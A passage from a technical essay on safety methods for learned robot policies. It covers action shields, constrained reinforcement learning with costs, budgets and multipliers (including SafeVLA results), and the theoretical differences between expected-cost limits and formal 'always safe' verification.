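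These filters correct one action at a time, so they may intervene only when the arm is already close to an obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that corrects the whole planned movement while the model is still generating it. The model, π0.5, produces ten actions at once by refining random numbers over ten rounds. After each round, the method predicts the gripper's path and makes the smallest change that keeps the gripper clear of obstacles. The model then continues from the corrected version, so it can adapt the rest of the movement.

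This raised the share of SafeLIBERO runs without a collision from AEGIS's 77.9% to 82.8%, and task success from 68.1% to 81.6%. On the longest tasks, success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AEGIS, which estimated the obstacles' positions from images, while English and colleagues took them directly from the simulator. Even with exact positions, 17% of runs had a collision. The program treats obstacles as spheres and, like AEGIS, protects only the gripper.

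### What shields cost

Shields often make robots more cautious than necessary. One reason, identified in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), is that many shields test whether an emergency manoeuvre is possible instead of whether the policy's own plan is safe. Suppose a robot is 0.40 m from an obstacle and about to turn away from it. Its plan may be safe, but a shield whose emergency manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line will prevent it from accelerating, because at a higher speed it could not stop before reaching the obstacle.

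Allowing a small risk can make a shield much less restrictive. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that the wind sometimes blows off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a long detour around the buildings, while shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between them. With the shields that allowed some risk, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

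A shield can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy always steers straight towards it. The safe action closest to the policy's choice may be to stop in front of the pillar, and the robot stays there because the policy keeps choosing the same action. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) proves that controllers combining a barrier function with a goal-seeking condition can create such resting points even for simple systems, and that the robot may return to them after a small push. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) calculates where these points lie and how to choose the controller's settings to remove them or confine them to a small area around the goal.

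A shield may also push a robot into situations that were rare in its learned policy's training data. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS sometimes raised the arm to unfamiliar heights, after which the model behaved erratically and failed to return to the task. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds a planned route around the obstacle and back to the model's original path. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose only from 47.2% to 49.7%, a difference of eight runs out of 320 that could easily be due to chance.

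Computing time depends on the type of shield. AEGIS's filter takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, and Agarwal and Raghunathan's almost always takes 2.2 milliseconds or less, while one call to π0.5 on the same laptop takes at least 177 milliseconds. Shields that enforce rules in temporal logic can be much slower. In the 2024 experiments on verification-guided shielding, a shield that checked every action made the policy 31 to 40 times slower to run, although it changed at most 11% of the actions. Verification-guided shielding, and later FEARL, therefore skip the check in certified regions.

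A shield needs a model of everything relevant to safety, even if the policy was learned without one. The model can leave out much of what the policy uses, such as the robot's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. But a shield can only keep a robot out of states that the model marks as unsafe. If a drone's vision system misclassifies a power line as a shadow, the shield will not stop the drone from flying into it.

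## Constrained learning: how costs, budgets and penalties train a policy

Constrained learning needs only a program that assigns a cost whenever something unsafe happens, and a budget for the expected cost, whereas proofs and shields need a mathematical description of whatever can cause harm.

### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The learner doesn't have to know the probabilities, because it can observe what its actions lead to.

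A *constrained Markov decision process* adds costs and a budget. The standard reference is a 1999 book of that name by Eitan Altman. The problem is to

maximise E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] subject to E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ b

where rₜ is the reward and cₜ the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor and b is the budget. As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, linear programming can solve such problems if the number of states is finite and the probabilities are known. A robot that works from camera images meets neither condition, so it has to learn.

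Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the wheeled robot's run. Without discounting, the expected cost J is the probability of a collision in a run, so a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one collision in 100 runs. Discounting would weaken this limit. With γ = 0.99, a collision half a minute into the run would count for only 0.05, so the robot could collide more often and stay within the budget if the collisions came late. The examples below therefore omit discounting.

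The budget applies to an average over runs. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also lists constraints on the average cost per step and on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a limit.

### Fixed penalties

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a fixed penalty, and then train the policy as usual. Suppose the wheeled robot could learn any of four policies:

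| Policy | Average reward | Chance of a collision per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Timid | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the fast policy scores 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.88, and the careful policy scores 0.799. The fast policy scores highest until the penalty reaches about 0.53. The careful policy scores highest from there to about 56, and the timid policy from 56 to 300. Above 300, the robot scores highest by staying in its dock.

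An engineer with a budget of 0.01 therefore needs a penalty between 0.53 and 56. But calculating that range requires the table, which nobody has before training. The range may also be narrow. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

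### A penalty that adapts

The alternative is to adjust λ during training, in which case it is a *multiplier*. After each round of training, the program measures the expected cost J and applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − b))

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the budget and falls while it is under. The maximum with zero prevents λ from becoming negative, which would reward the robot for collisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

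Suppose that b = 0.01, α = 1 and λ starts at zero, and that each round of training finds the best of the four policies for the current multiplier.

| Round | λ during training | Best policy | J | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.20 | 0 + (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | Fast | 0.20 | 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 + 0.19 = 0.57 |

In the fourth round, the careful policy scores 0.794 and the fast one 0.786, so the robot switches to the careful policy. Its cost now equals the budget, and λ stays at 0.57. The engineer had to choose only the budget and the step size, but for three rounds the robot crashed in one run out of five. This is one reason developers prefer to train in simulation.

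The program has to estimate J from a limited number of runs. If it observes 100 runs per round, a policy that exactly meets a budget of 0.01 will have no collisions in 37% of rounds and two or more in 26%, so λ will drift up and down by chance. To check whether a policy meets a budget of one collision in a million runs, the program would need millions of runs per round. The method is much better suited to frequent, minor violations than to rare disasters.

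An adaptive multiplier may not be much better than a tuned fixed penalty. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on the same trained networks. The adaptive multiplier lowered the violation rate by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points in three simulated environments, but also lowered the reward in one of them. The multiplier's main advantage is that it can find a suitable weight within a single training process.

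### What the duality theorems establish

The example worked neatly because one policy exactly met the budget. If the budget is 0.05 instead, λ rises to 0.60 and the robot becomes careful. Its cost is then below the budget, so λ falls by 0.04 per round. After two rounds, λ reaches 0.52 and the robot drives fast again. From then on, the robot keeps switching between careful and fast driving, and drives fast in about one round out of five.

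The best solution for this budget is a random mixture that drives fast in 21% of runs and carefully in the rest. It **uses up the whole budget**, colliding in 5% of runs, and earns 0.821, even though the careful policy earns 0.80 with a fifth as many collisions.

Such mixtures are the key to the theory of multipliers. For any λ, consider the highest score that a policy can achieve on

reward − λ(J − b)

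For a policy within the budget, J − b is zero or negative, so its score is at least its reward. The highest score is therefore an upper limit on the reward of any policy within the budget. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this limit as low as possible. The *duality gap* is the difference between that lowest limit and the highest reward a policy within the budget can earn.

In the example, the lowest limit is 0.821, at λ ≈ 0.53. The mixture earns exactly this, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to use only one of the four policies, it could earn at most 0.80, leaving a gap of 0.021.

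*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero when the constraints limit how often the robot is in unsafe states. The theorem allows any policy, including random ones. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy meets the constraints with some margin.

A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary policy. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most

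(B + λ*)ε/(1 − γ)

where B is the largest possible reward per step and λ* is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With γ = 0.99, the denominator makes the loss 100 times as large, so the network has to be a good approximation.

Paternain and colleagues also proved that repeated updates bring the upper limit close to the true optimum. Smaller steps bring it closer but take more rounds. The proof assumes that for every λ, reinforcement learning finds a policy whose score is within a fixed amount of the best possible. They consider this assumption reasonable because the algorithms perform well in practice, but checking it for a large network is impractical.

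Even under these assumptions, the convergence theorem bounds the upper limit but not the cost of the last policy. With a budget of 0.05 and a multiplier of λ = 0.52, the upper limit is 0.822, almost exactly the optimum. But the best policy for that multiplier is the fast one, which collides four times as often as the budget allows.

The theorems also don't cover a budget of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy can stay below that budget. In the example, a budget of zero would make λ rise after every round with a collision and never fall. The robot would be careful for about 5,500 rounds and timid for another 244,000 before it settled on staying in the dock, the only one of the four policies that never collides.

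### Keeping costs down during training

A multiplier rises only after the robot has exceeded its budget. Achiam and colleagues designed *constrained policy optimization* (CPO) to keep every policy's cost near the budget from the start. At each update, CPO uses recent runs to predict how changing the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change that most improves the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one.

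They proved that if every update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

b + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

where δ limits how much the policy can change, and ε is the largest difference that following the new policy for one step would make to the expected cost from any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140 above the budget. If the robot pays at most 1 per step, its discounted cost can never exceed 100, so this bound guarantees nothing.

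The practical algorithm also relies on approximations and needs a recovery step when an update exceeds the budget. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, it still kept costs close to the budget, and almost exactly at it in the simplest tasks. Training with multipliers usually brought costs to the budget eventually, but controlled them less reliably along the way. With this method, the four-legged robot kept roughly to its budget until it learned to run, around update 350, when its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

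Multiplier methods remained in use after CPO. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel report that simple multiplier methods had performed as well as CPO or better in a later comparison. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a successor to CPO that changes how the distance between policies is measured so that updates become more cautious near the limit.

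Stooke and colleagues also explained why costs oscillate under the ordinary update. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is over the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. By then it is too high, and the cost falls further than necessary. The multiplier then declines until the cost exceeds the budget again.

Engineers know this problem from thermostats and motors, where a controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the usual remedy, *PID control*, which sets the multiplier from three quantities:

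- the current excess over the budget (proportional)
- the sum of past excesses (integral), which is all that the ordinary update uses
- how fast the cost is changing (derivative)

On a task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the PID method's average cost was 13.72, but the costliest 1% of runs reached 83 or more. The paper's own method is instead designed to keep the cost within the limit with probability 1.

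The benchmark paper *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports that too large a step size for the multiplier causes oscillations, while too small a step size slows learning.

Researchers are still working on this instability. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a broadly recognized challenge" and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so that training responds at once. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that adapts to changes during training. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier jumps between its lowest and highest values as the cost crosses the budget, and proposes a smooth response instead.

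### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained learning to a vision-language-action model. They started with SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitating expert demonstrations in simulation. SPOC receives a written instruction and images from two cameras, and chooses among 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning 30 degrees or moving the arm 2 cm.

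The robot had to search a simulated house for an object, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch one from elsewhere in the house. Each run lasted at most 600 steps. Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in houses they had not used for training.

They wrote the hazards as logical predicates and added a cost at each step where one was true. In the paper's first version, the cost is 1 if the robot collides with something that could damage it. A further 1 is added if one object moves or turns by more than a set amount during the step, or 2 if two or more objects do. A verifier could use the same predicates in a specification, with □ to require that they are never true, whereas constrained learning counts how often they are true.

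How an engineer counts costs matters. Under these definitions, knocking over five objects at once adds no more to the cost than knocking over two, and pushing a vase slowly enough adds nothing. Training adds the two kinds of cost together, so the robot can also stay within its budget by damaging more objects if it bumps into fewer walls.

The first version initially required every run to comply with the constraints. Zhang and colleagues then wrote that solving this directly with reinforcement learning was not feasible, and replaced the requirement with a limit on the expected cost. A policy can meet this limit while violating the constraints in every run.

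The budget was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a policy trained from the same starting model by reinforcement learning for task success alone. For the search task, that was about 2.5. Training took 15 million steps for searching and for picking up, and 25 million for fetching.

The table gives each policy's average cost per run, with its success rate in brackets. Training for the fixed-penalty policy subtracted 1 from the reward for each unit of cost.

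| Task | Budget | FLaRe | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2.47 | 12.356 (82.2%) | 4.755 (75.0%) | 1.854 (86.5%) |
| Pick up | 1.42 | 7.076 (91.2%) | 7.496 (91.8%) | 0.372 (92.8%) |
| Fetch | 8.67 | 43.364 (60.5%) | 18.190 (45.0%) | 8.084 (63.7%) |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total cost was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. Its success rates were slightly higher, but with 171 to 200 test scenes per task, the differences could be due to chance. The fixed penalty reduced costs in two tasks but also lowered success rates considerably, and it didn't reduce costs in the third.

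The search policy was within its budget but still averaged nearly two units of cost per run, so a robot that searched a house ten times a day would accumulate about 19 units a day. Fetching averaged more than eight units per run. Another table in the first version implies 8.984, which would be slightly over the budget.

Zhang and colleagues also trained search policies with other budgets. With a budget of 10% of FLaRe's cost, the average cost was 1.162 and the robot succeeded in 82.2% of runs. With a budget of 50%, the average cost was 5.909 and the success rate was 86.8%. Both policies used nearly all of their budgets, as the theory would suggest. Raising the budget from 20% to 50% more than tripled the cost and added only 0.3 percentage points to the success rate.

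The worst runs improved as well. Zhang and colleagues report that none of SafeVLA's runs in the test set they analysed had a cost above 10, and that its highest cost was 1/35 of FLaRe's. Since no test set had more than 200 scenes, the true rate of runs with a cost above 10 could still be about 1.5%.

The SafeVLA paper also claims that the method's cost is independent of whether the robot succeeds, but the evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. Costs were somewhat higher in failed runs, with a correlation of −0.18 between success and cost. The p-value was 0.014, which is not significant at the paper's 1% threshold but would be at the more common 5% threshold.

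### How SafeVLA performed in unfamiliar conditions

The budget applied to the training conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the simulated houses, the average cost of searching rose from 1.854 to 3.095, over the budget. New lighting raised it to 2.490, and changing colours, lighting and materials together raised it to 3.212. In fetching, new colours raised the cost to 15.337, nearly twice the budget. These costs are still far below FLaRe's in familiar conditions, and success fell by at most about six percentage points.

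Zhang and colleagues report in the abstract of the paper's final version that the method can also handle extreme failure scenarios, and that the safe behaviour it teaches generalises robustly to unfamiliar conditions. The tests with new colours show that a policy can be robust in this sense and still exceed its budget.

To do all this, constrained learning needed a simulator that could reproduce events such as furniture toppling and a program that could recognise them, but no equations for how furniture topples or which images a camera might produce.

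The simulator must be realistic, though it need not be mathematically tractable. The first version of the paper included no physical tests. The final version adds a demonstration on a physical robot but reports no figures for it, so readers cannot tell whether the robot stayed within its budget. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues wrote that reliable operation in the real world would also require external protection, such as physical barriers or filters on the robot's actions.

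## Whether the two differ in kind or in degree

The predicates that defined SafeVLA's costs could equally define a specification, and lowering its budget made unsafe events rarer. This suggests a difference of degree, in which constrained learning is a looser version of verification and approaches it as budgets shrink and runs accumulate. The argument that the two differ in kind has three premises:

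- "Always safe" is a requirement that each run satisfies or violates by itself, while an expected cost belongs to the whole distribution of runs.
- No budget above zero implies "always safe".
- Training gives evidence from a sample of runs, while a proof covers every run of a model.

All three are true of the two methods as engineers usually use them. But each is open to an objection, and the objections show that the argument combines two separate differences.

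### Requirements on runs and requirements on policies

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes requirements that cannot be checked one run at a time. It defines a *trace property* as a set of runs, which a system satisfies if every one of its runs is in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of runs, so it specifies which whole systems are acceptable.

Their examples include two agreements about how fast a computer service must respond. An agreement that the mean response time in each execution is less than one second is a trace property, because an inspector can check each execution alone. If the agreement instead limits the mean over all executions, it is not a trace property, because whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

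A budget for expected cost resembles the second agreement. Suppose the wheeled robot is allowed an average of one collision in 100 runs, and it hits the obstacle in one run. That run violates "the robot never hits the obstacle", but it doesn't determine whether the robot meets the budget, because that also depends on all the other runs.

The requirement "always safe" also sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and Clarkson and Schneider show how to rewrite any trace property as a hyperproperty. It differs in that checking each run separately is enough, which matters for both testing and design.

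One recorded collision refutes the claim that a robot is always safe, but no finite set of recordings strictly refutes the claim that its average number of collisions is within a limit, because other runs could still bring the average down. Clarkson and Schneider classify mean response time over all executions, which is also an average, as *hyperliveness*, the counterpart of liveness for whole systems. A long series of collisions is strong statistical evidence that the robot exceeds its limit, but it doesn't prove it.

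Engineers often *refine* a system during design, replacing it with one that allows only some of the original's runs. If every run of the original satisfied a trace property, every remaining run does too. One braking proof therefore covers any policy behind a shield, because the policy can only choose among runs the shield allows.

Refining a system, which means removing some of its possible runs, can make it violate a hyperproperty it used to satisfy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if a programmer removes the first two options, the program always reveals it. Similarly, suppose a robot chooses with equal probability between a route with no collisions and a route with collisions in 2% of runs. Its average collision rate of 1% meets a budget of 1%. If building work closes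 the safe route, every remaining run was possible before, but the robot now collides twice as often as the budget allows.

### Why no positive budget implies "always"

If each collision counts as 1 and the budget is an average of 0.01 per run, a robot that makes ten runs a day can stay within the budget and still have about 36 collisions a year. A smaller budget lowers this number, but any budget above zero permits some collisions.

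The same average cost can also be spread over runs in different ways. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* with a robot that has two actions. Going left earns 1 unit of reward, causes 1 unit of damage and returns the robot to where it was. Going right ends the run.

Suppose the expected damage may be at most 5 units. Among policies that consider only the current state, the best one goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It causes more than 10 units of damage whenever it goes left at least 11 times in a row, which happens with probability (5/6)¹¹, or about 13%.

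If instead the damage must stay at or below 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right. The table compares these two policies with a third, which tosses a weighted coin at the start and either goes left 11 times or ends the run immediately.

| Policy | Average reward | Average damage | Runs with damage above 5 | Runs with damage above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left exactly five times | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
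| Left with probability 5/6 each time | 5 | 5 | 33% | 13% |
| Left 11 times with probability 5/11, otherwise right | 5 | 5 | 45% | 45% |

All three policies earn the same reward and use the whole budget, so learning under a limit on expected cost does not favor the first. By Markov's inequality, if costs are never negative and the expected cost is at most b, a cost of k or more has probability at most b/k. With a budget of 5, the probability of damage of 11 or more is therefore at most 5/11, and the third policy reaches that bound.

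To meet the limit with probability one, the robot has to track how much damage it has caused. A policy that depends only on the current state must always go right, because if it had any chance of going left, the robot could go left six times and exceed the limit. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining damage allowance to the state. The allowance starts at 5 and falls by 1 with each unit of damage, and the robot goes left until the allowance reaches zero.

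### A budget of zero

An engineer could avoid the problem with positive budgets by setting the budget to zero. If costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that any positive cost has probability zero. If a cost of at least c > 0 had probability p > 0, the expected cost would be at least pc, which is more than zero.

Castellano and colleagues use this fact in their proof. They define a new cost that is 1 when damage occurs after the allowance has run out and 0 otherwise. The damage then stays within 5 with probability one exactly when the expected new cost is zero. So a limit on expected cost can express a requirement that must hold with probability one, and the second premise is true only for positive budgets.

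"With probability one" is still slightly weaker than "in every run", because it allows failures in runs that have probability zero in the model. Suppose every training run of the wheeled robot starts at least 2 m from the obstacle. A policy that crashes whenever it starts 1 m away can still have an expected cost of zero, because training never includes such starts, whereas the braking theorem covers them. In a finite model, an engineer can remove the difference by giving every permitted start and disturbance a nonzero probability.

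It is harder to find out whether a policy has an expected cost of zero. If it has a probability p of a violation in each run, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs bring the bound to 0.3%, and a million bring it to 3 in a million. At ten runs a day, the million would take 274 years. The bound never reaches zero, and it assumes that the policy stays the same and that the tests resemble its use.

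Training towards a zero budget is also difficult. The duality theorem by Paternain and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes *Slater's condition*, which requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with a margin.

Problems with finitely many states and actions are an exception, because they are *linear programmes*. The learner chooses how often to take each action in each state, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. For a linear programme, the duality gap is zero whenever an optimal solution exists, even if no policy keeps the cost strictly below the budget. In the earlier example with four policies, a multiplier above 300 was enough to make the robot stay in its dock, which was the only way to meet a budget of zero.

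With infinitely many policies, there may be no such multiplier. Suppose the robot can reach any collision probability x by driving faster or slower, and its reward is √x. For a multiplier λ of at least 0.5, training maximises √x − λx, and the best choice is

x = 1/(4λ²)

With the multiplier λ set to 10, the robot collides in one run out of 400, and with λ set to 100, in one out of 40,000. The best policy for any λ, however large, still has collisions.

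### Constraints stricter than an average

One objection to the first premise is that constrained learning does not have to limit an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint. Five appear below, and the other two are special cases of those five.

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total | The average total cost of a run is at most b |
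| Expected, at each step | The average cost at step t is at most bₜ, for every t |
| Chance | The probability that a run contains any unsafe state is at most δ |
| Almost-sure total | With probability one, the total cost of a run is at most b |
| Almost-sure, at each step | With probability one, the cost at step t is at most bₜ, for every t |

If each unsafe step counts as 1 and every bₜ is zero, the last constraint requires every step to be safe with probability one. Except for runs that have probability zero, this is the same as "always safe" for the length of the run. The first premise therefore describes the usual form of constrained learning, but not every form.

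A chance constraint lies between the two. Each run is either safe or unsafe, as with a specification, but the limit applies to the share of runs that are unsafe. An engineer can enforce such a limit through an average. Every unsafe run contains at least one unsafe step, so

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

Limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per run ensures that at most 1% of runs contain an unsafe step. The converse is false, because a robot that gets stuck against a wall for 1,000 steps in 1% of its runs meets a chance limit of 1% but averages 10 unsafe steps per run. Limiting the average during training is therefore a cautious substitute for the chance constraint, and it may rule out policies that the chance constraint would allow.

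Discounting weakens this implication. An unsafe step at or before time T adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so Paternain and colleagues need a budget of γᵀδ to keep the risk of an unsafe step by time T below δ. For an hour of 36,000 steps and a risk of 1%, a discount factor of 0.99 would require a budget of about 10⁻¹⁵⁹. A factor of 0.9999 would require about 0.00027, which is at least conceivable.

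Wachi and colleagues also argue that limits on the expected amount at each step can express any limit on the expected total. This is true only if the step limits may depend on the policy. Suppose the expected total over two steps may be at most 1. One policy may use all of it at the first step, and another at the second. Fixed limits that permit both policies must allow 1 at each step, so they also permit a policy that uses 1 at each step, for a total of 2. The corresponding claim for almost-sure limits holds, because the limit at each step can be whatever remains of the allowed total, which the robot can calculate from its run so far.

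According to the survey, stricter constraints tend to lower the reward. They also change which guarantees are available. The survey lists no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO or PID multipliers, two of the best-known methods for limiting expected totals. Of the eight methods it lists for limits that must hold almost surely at each step with a fixed threshold, seven have guarantees both during and after training, though those guarantees require their own assumptions.

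*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, called MASE. Its intended applications include Mars rovers, for which safety "on average" would not be enough because a single violation could end the mission. MASE estimates how unsafe each action is, with a margin of error, and permits an action only if the upper end of the estimate is within the limit. If the robot reaches a state where no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop and starts again, and the learner penalises the action that led to that state.

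If the margins of error are correct for all states and actions with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stays within every limit with at least that probability, even during training. The guarantee also assumes that the emergency stop works from any state and returns the robot to its starting state. A wheeled robot in an inevitable collision state has no such stop, so an engineer would have to keep it out of those states, as the invariant d > v²/2b does.

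### A humanoid and a drone

A recent experiment suggests why constraints on averages remain common even when the theory allows stricter ones. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that can handle chance constraints. Each update stays as close as possible to the change that would most improve the reward, while meeting a condition designed to keep the policy within its safety limit. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between obstacles.

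When they tried to train directly on the chance constraint, learning tended to stall. They suggest that the signal may be too sparse, since a humanoid episode has 500 steps but the constraint yields only one number, which records whether the whole episode was safe. They therefore trained on a cumulative cost that rises with each unsafe step and falls slightly with each safe one. SafeVLA had similarly replaced a requirement on every run with a requirement on an expectation over runs.

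Without discounting, their cumulative constraint implies that the chance of any unsafe step in an episode is at most δ. Training worked better with discounting, but discounting loosens the bound, and Mestres and colleagues give a formula for how much. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a 1% limit over the humanoid's 500 steps becomes about 30%. Over the 1,000 steps of a drone episode, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

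Mestres and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the constraint violation stays small throughout training if the first policy is safe. How small depends on the bias of the learner's estimates and on the number of runs per update. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, their formula requires about 35 billion runs per update to keep the sampling error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, assuming each component of the estimated gradient is at most 1. They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the conditions on the number of runs or on step sizes.

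The robots still performed well. In simulation, the humanoid violated its limits in far fewer episodes than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it eventually earned a similar reward on the walking task. On the squatting task, the method was safer than both CPO and training with a multiplier. A fixed penalty did about as well when its weight suited the task. The policies also worked on the physical robots without further training. These results are good evidence that the method makes violations rarer, but they come from the episodes the robots completed, not from the theorems.

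### Proofs of probabilities, and guarantees from samples

The third premise is that training samples runs, while a proof covers all of them. One objection is that a proof may be about a probability, like Mathiesen and colleagues' bound of 87% for a vehicle model. Such a proof has no sampling error, but it allows some runs to be unsafe.

A proof holds only for its model. But a policy trained in simulation also depends on a model, the simulator, and sampling adds a second source of error. Even if the simulator were perfect, after n runs without a violation the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The remaining advantage of a proof is that, for a given model, it removes this sampling uncertainty.

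Could a learner also remove it, given enough samples? The usual standard for learning from samples is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the specification is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples needed may grow with the number of states and actions and with the precision required, but it may not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

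*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula in linear temporal logic is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always safe", "eventually reaches the goal" and most of the formulas for which engineers use temporal logic do not.

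The proof uses pairs of environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose a robot patrols one of two buildings and does not know which. At each step it keeps left or right, and usually nothing happens. In the first building, keeping left has probability p of causing a collision, and keeping right has probability p of taking the robot to a dock where it is safe forever. In the second building, the sides are reversed.

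Until the robot has seen a collision or found the dock, it can only guess which side is safe. The chance that it has seen either within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, then after 100,000 steps the robot still has a 90% chance of having learned nothing. To be right with a probability of 1 − δ, a learner needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For 95% confidence, this is about 2.3 million when p is one in a million and 2.3 billion when p is one in a billion. Whatever number of samples an engineer fixes in advance, some value of p makes it too small.

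A robot that patrols for ever on the wrong side will eventually collide, however small p is. Over a limited time, though, a danger too rare to detect adds little to the risk. For example, a p of one in a billion would add less than 0.004 percentage points over an hour of 36,000 steps.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on environments of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed before they had a 90% chance of producing a nearly optimal policy.

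The theorem applies to a learner that has no information about the environment's probabilities and must succeed in every possible environment. It holds even if the learner can start a simulator in any state, provided that it can only sample what happens next. A verifier avoids the problem because an engineer has given it the model, including which events are possible. The theorem therefore shows how much difference that information makes. It does not show that learned policies are unsafe, and engineers can still verify a policy after training.

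There are several ways round the result, each of which gives something up:

- *Set a deadline.* "Safe for the next 36,000 steps" is learnable. The guarantee is still only that the policy is probably close to the best possible.
- *Accept whatever precision results.* Some algorithms run for a fixed time and then report the ε they have achieved. It may be 1, which guarantees nothing.
- *Change the objective.* An engineer can replace "always" with a requirement that gives less weight to violations in the distant future.
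- *Give up a fixed number of samples.* *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) presents an algorithm that almost surely produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. No limit on when that stage arrives can hold for every environment.
- *Assume a smallest probability.* If every possible event has a probability of at least μ, a learner that samples long enough will probably see them all.

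Castellano and colleagues take the last of these routes. To find out how much damage allowance the robot needs in each state, their algorithm has to know which events are possible but not how likely they are. It considers the worst possible outcome of each action, followed by the best action from there, much as a shield's game calculation does. For each pair of a state and an action, the learner needs at least

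(1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

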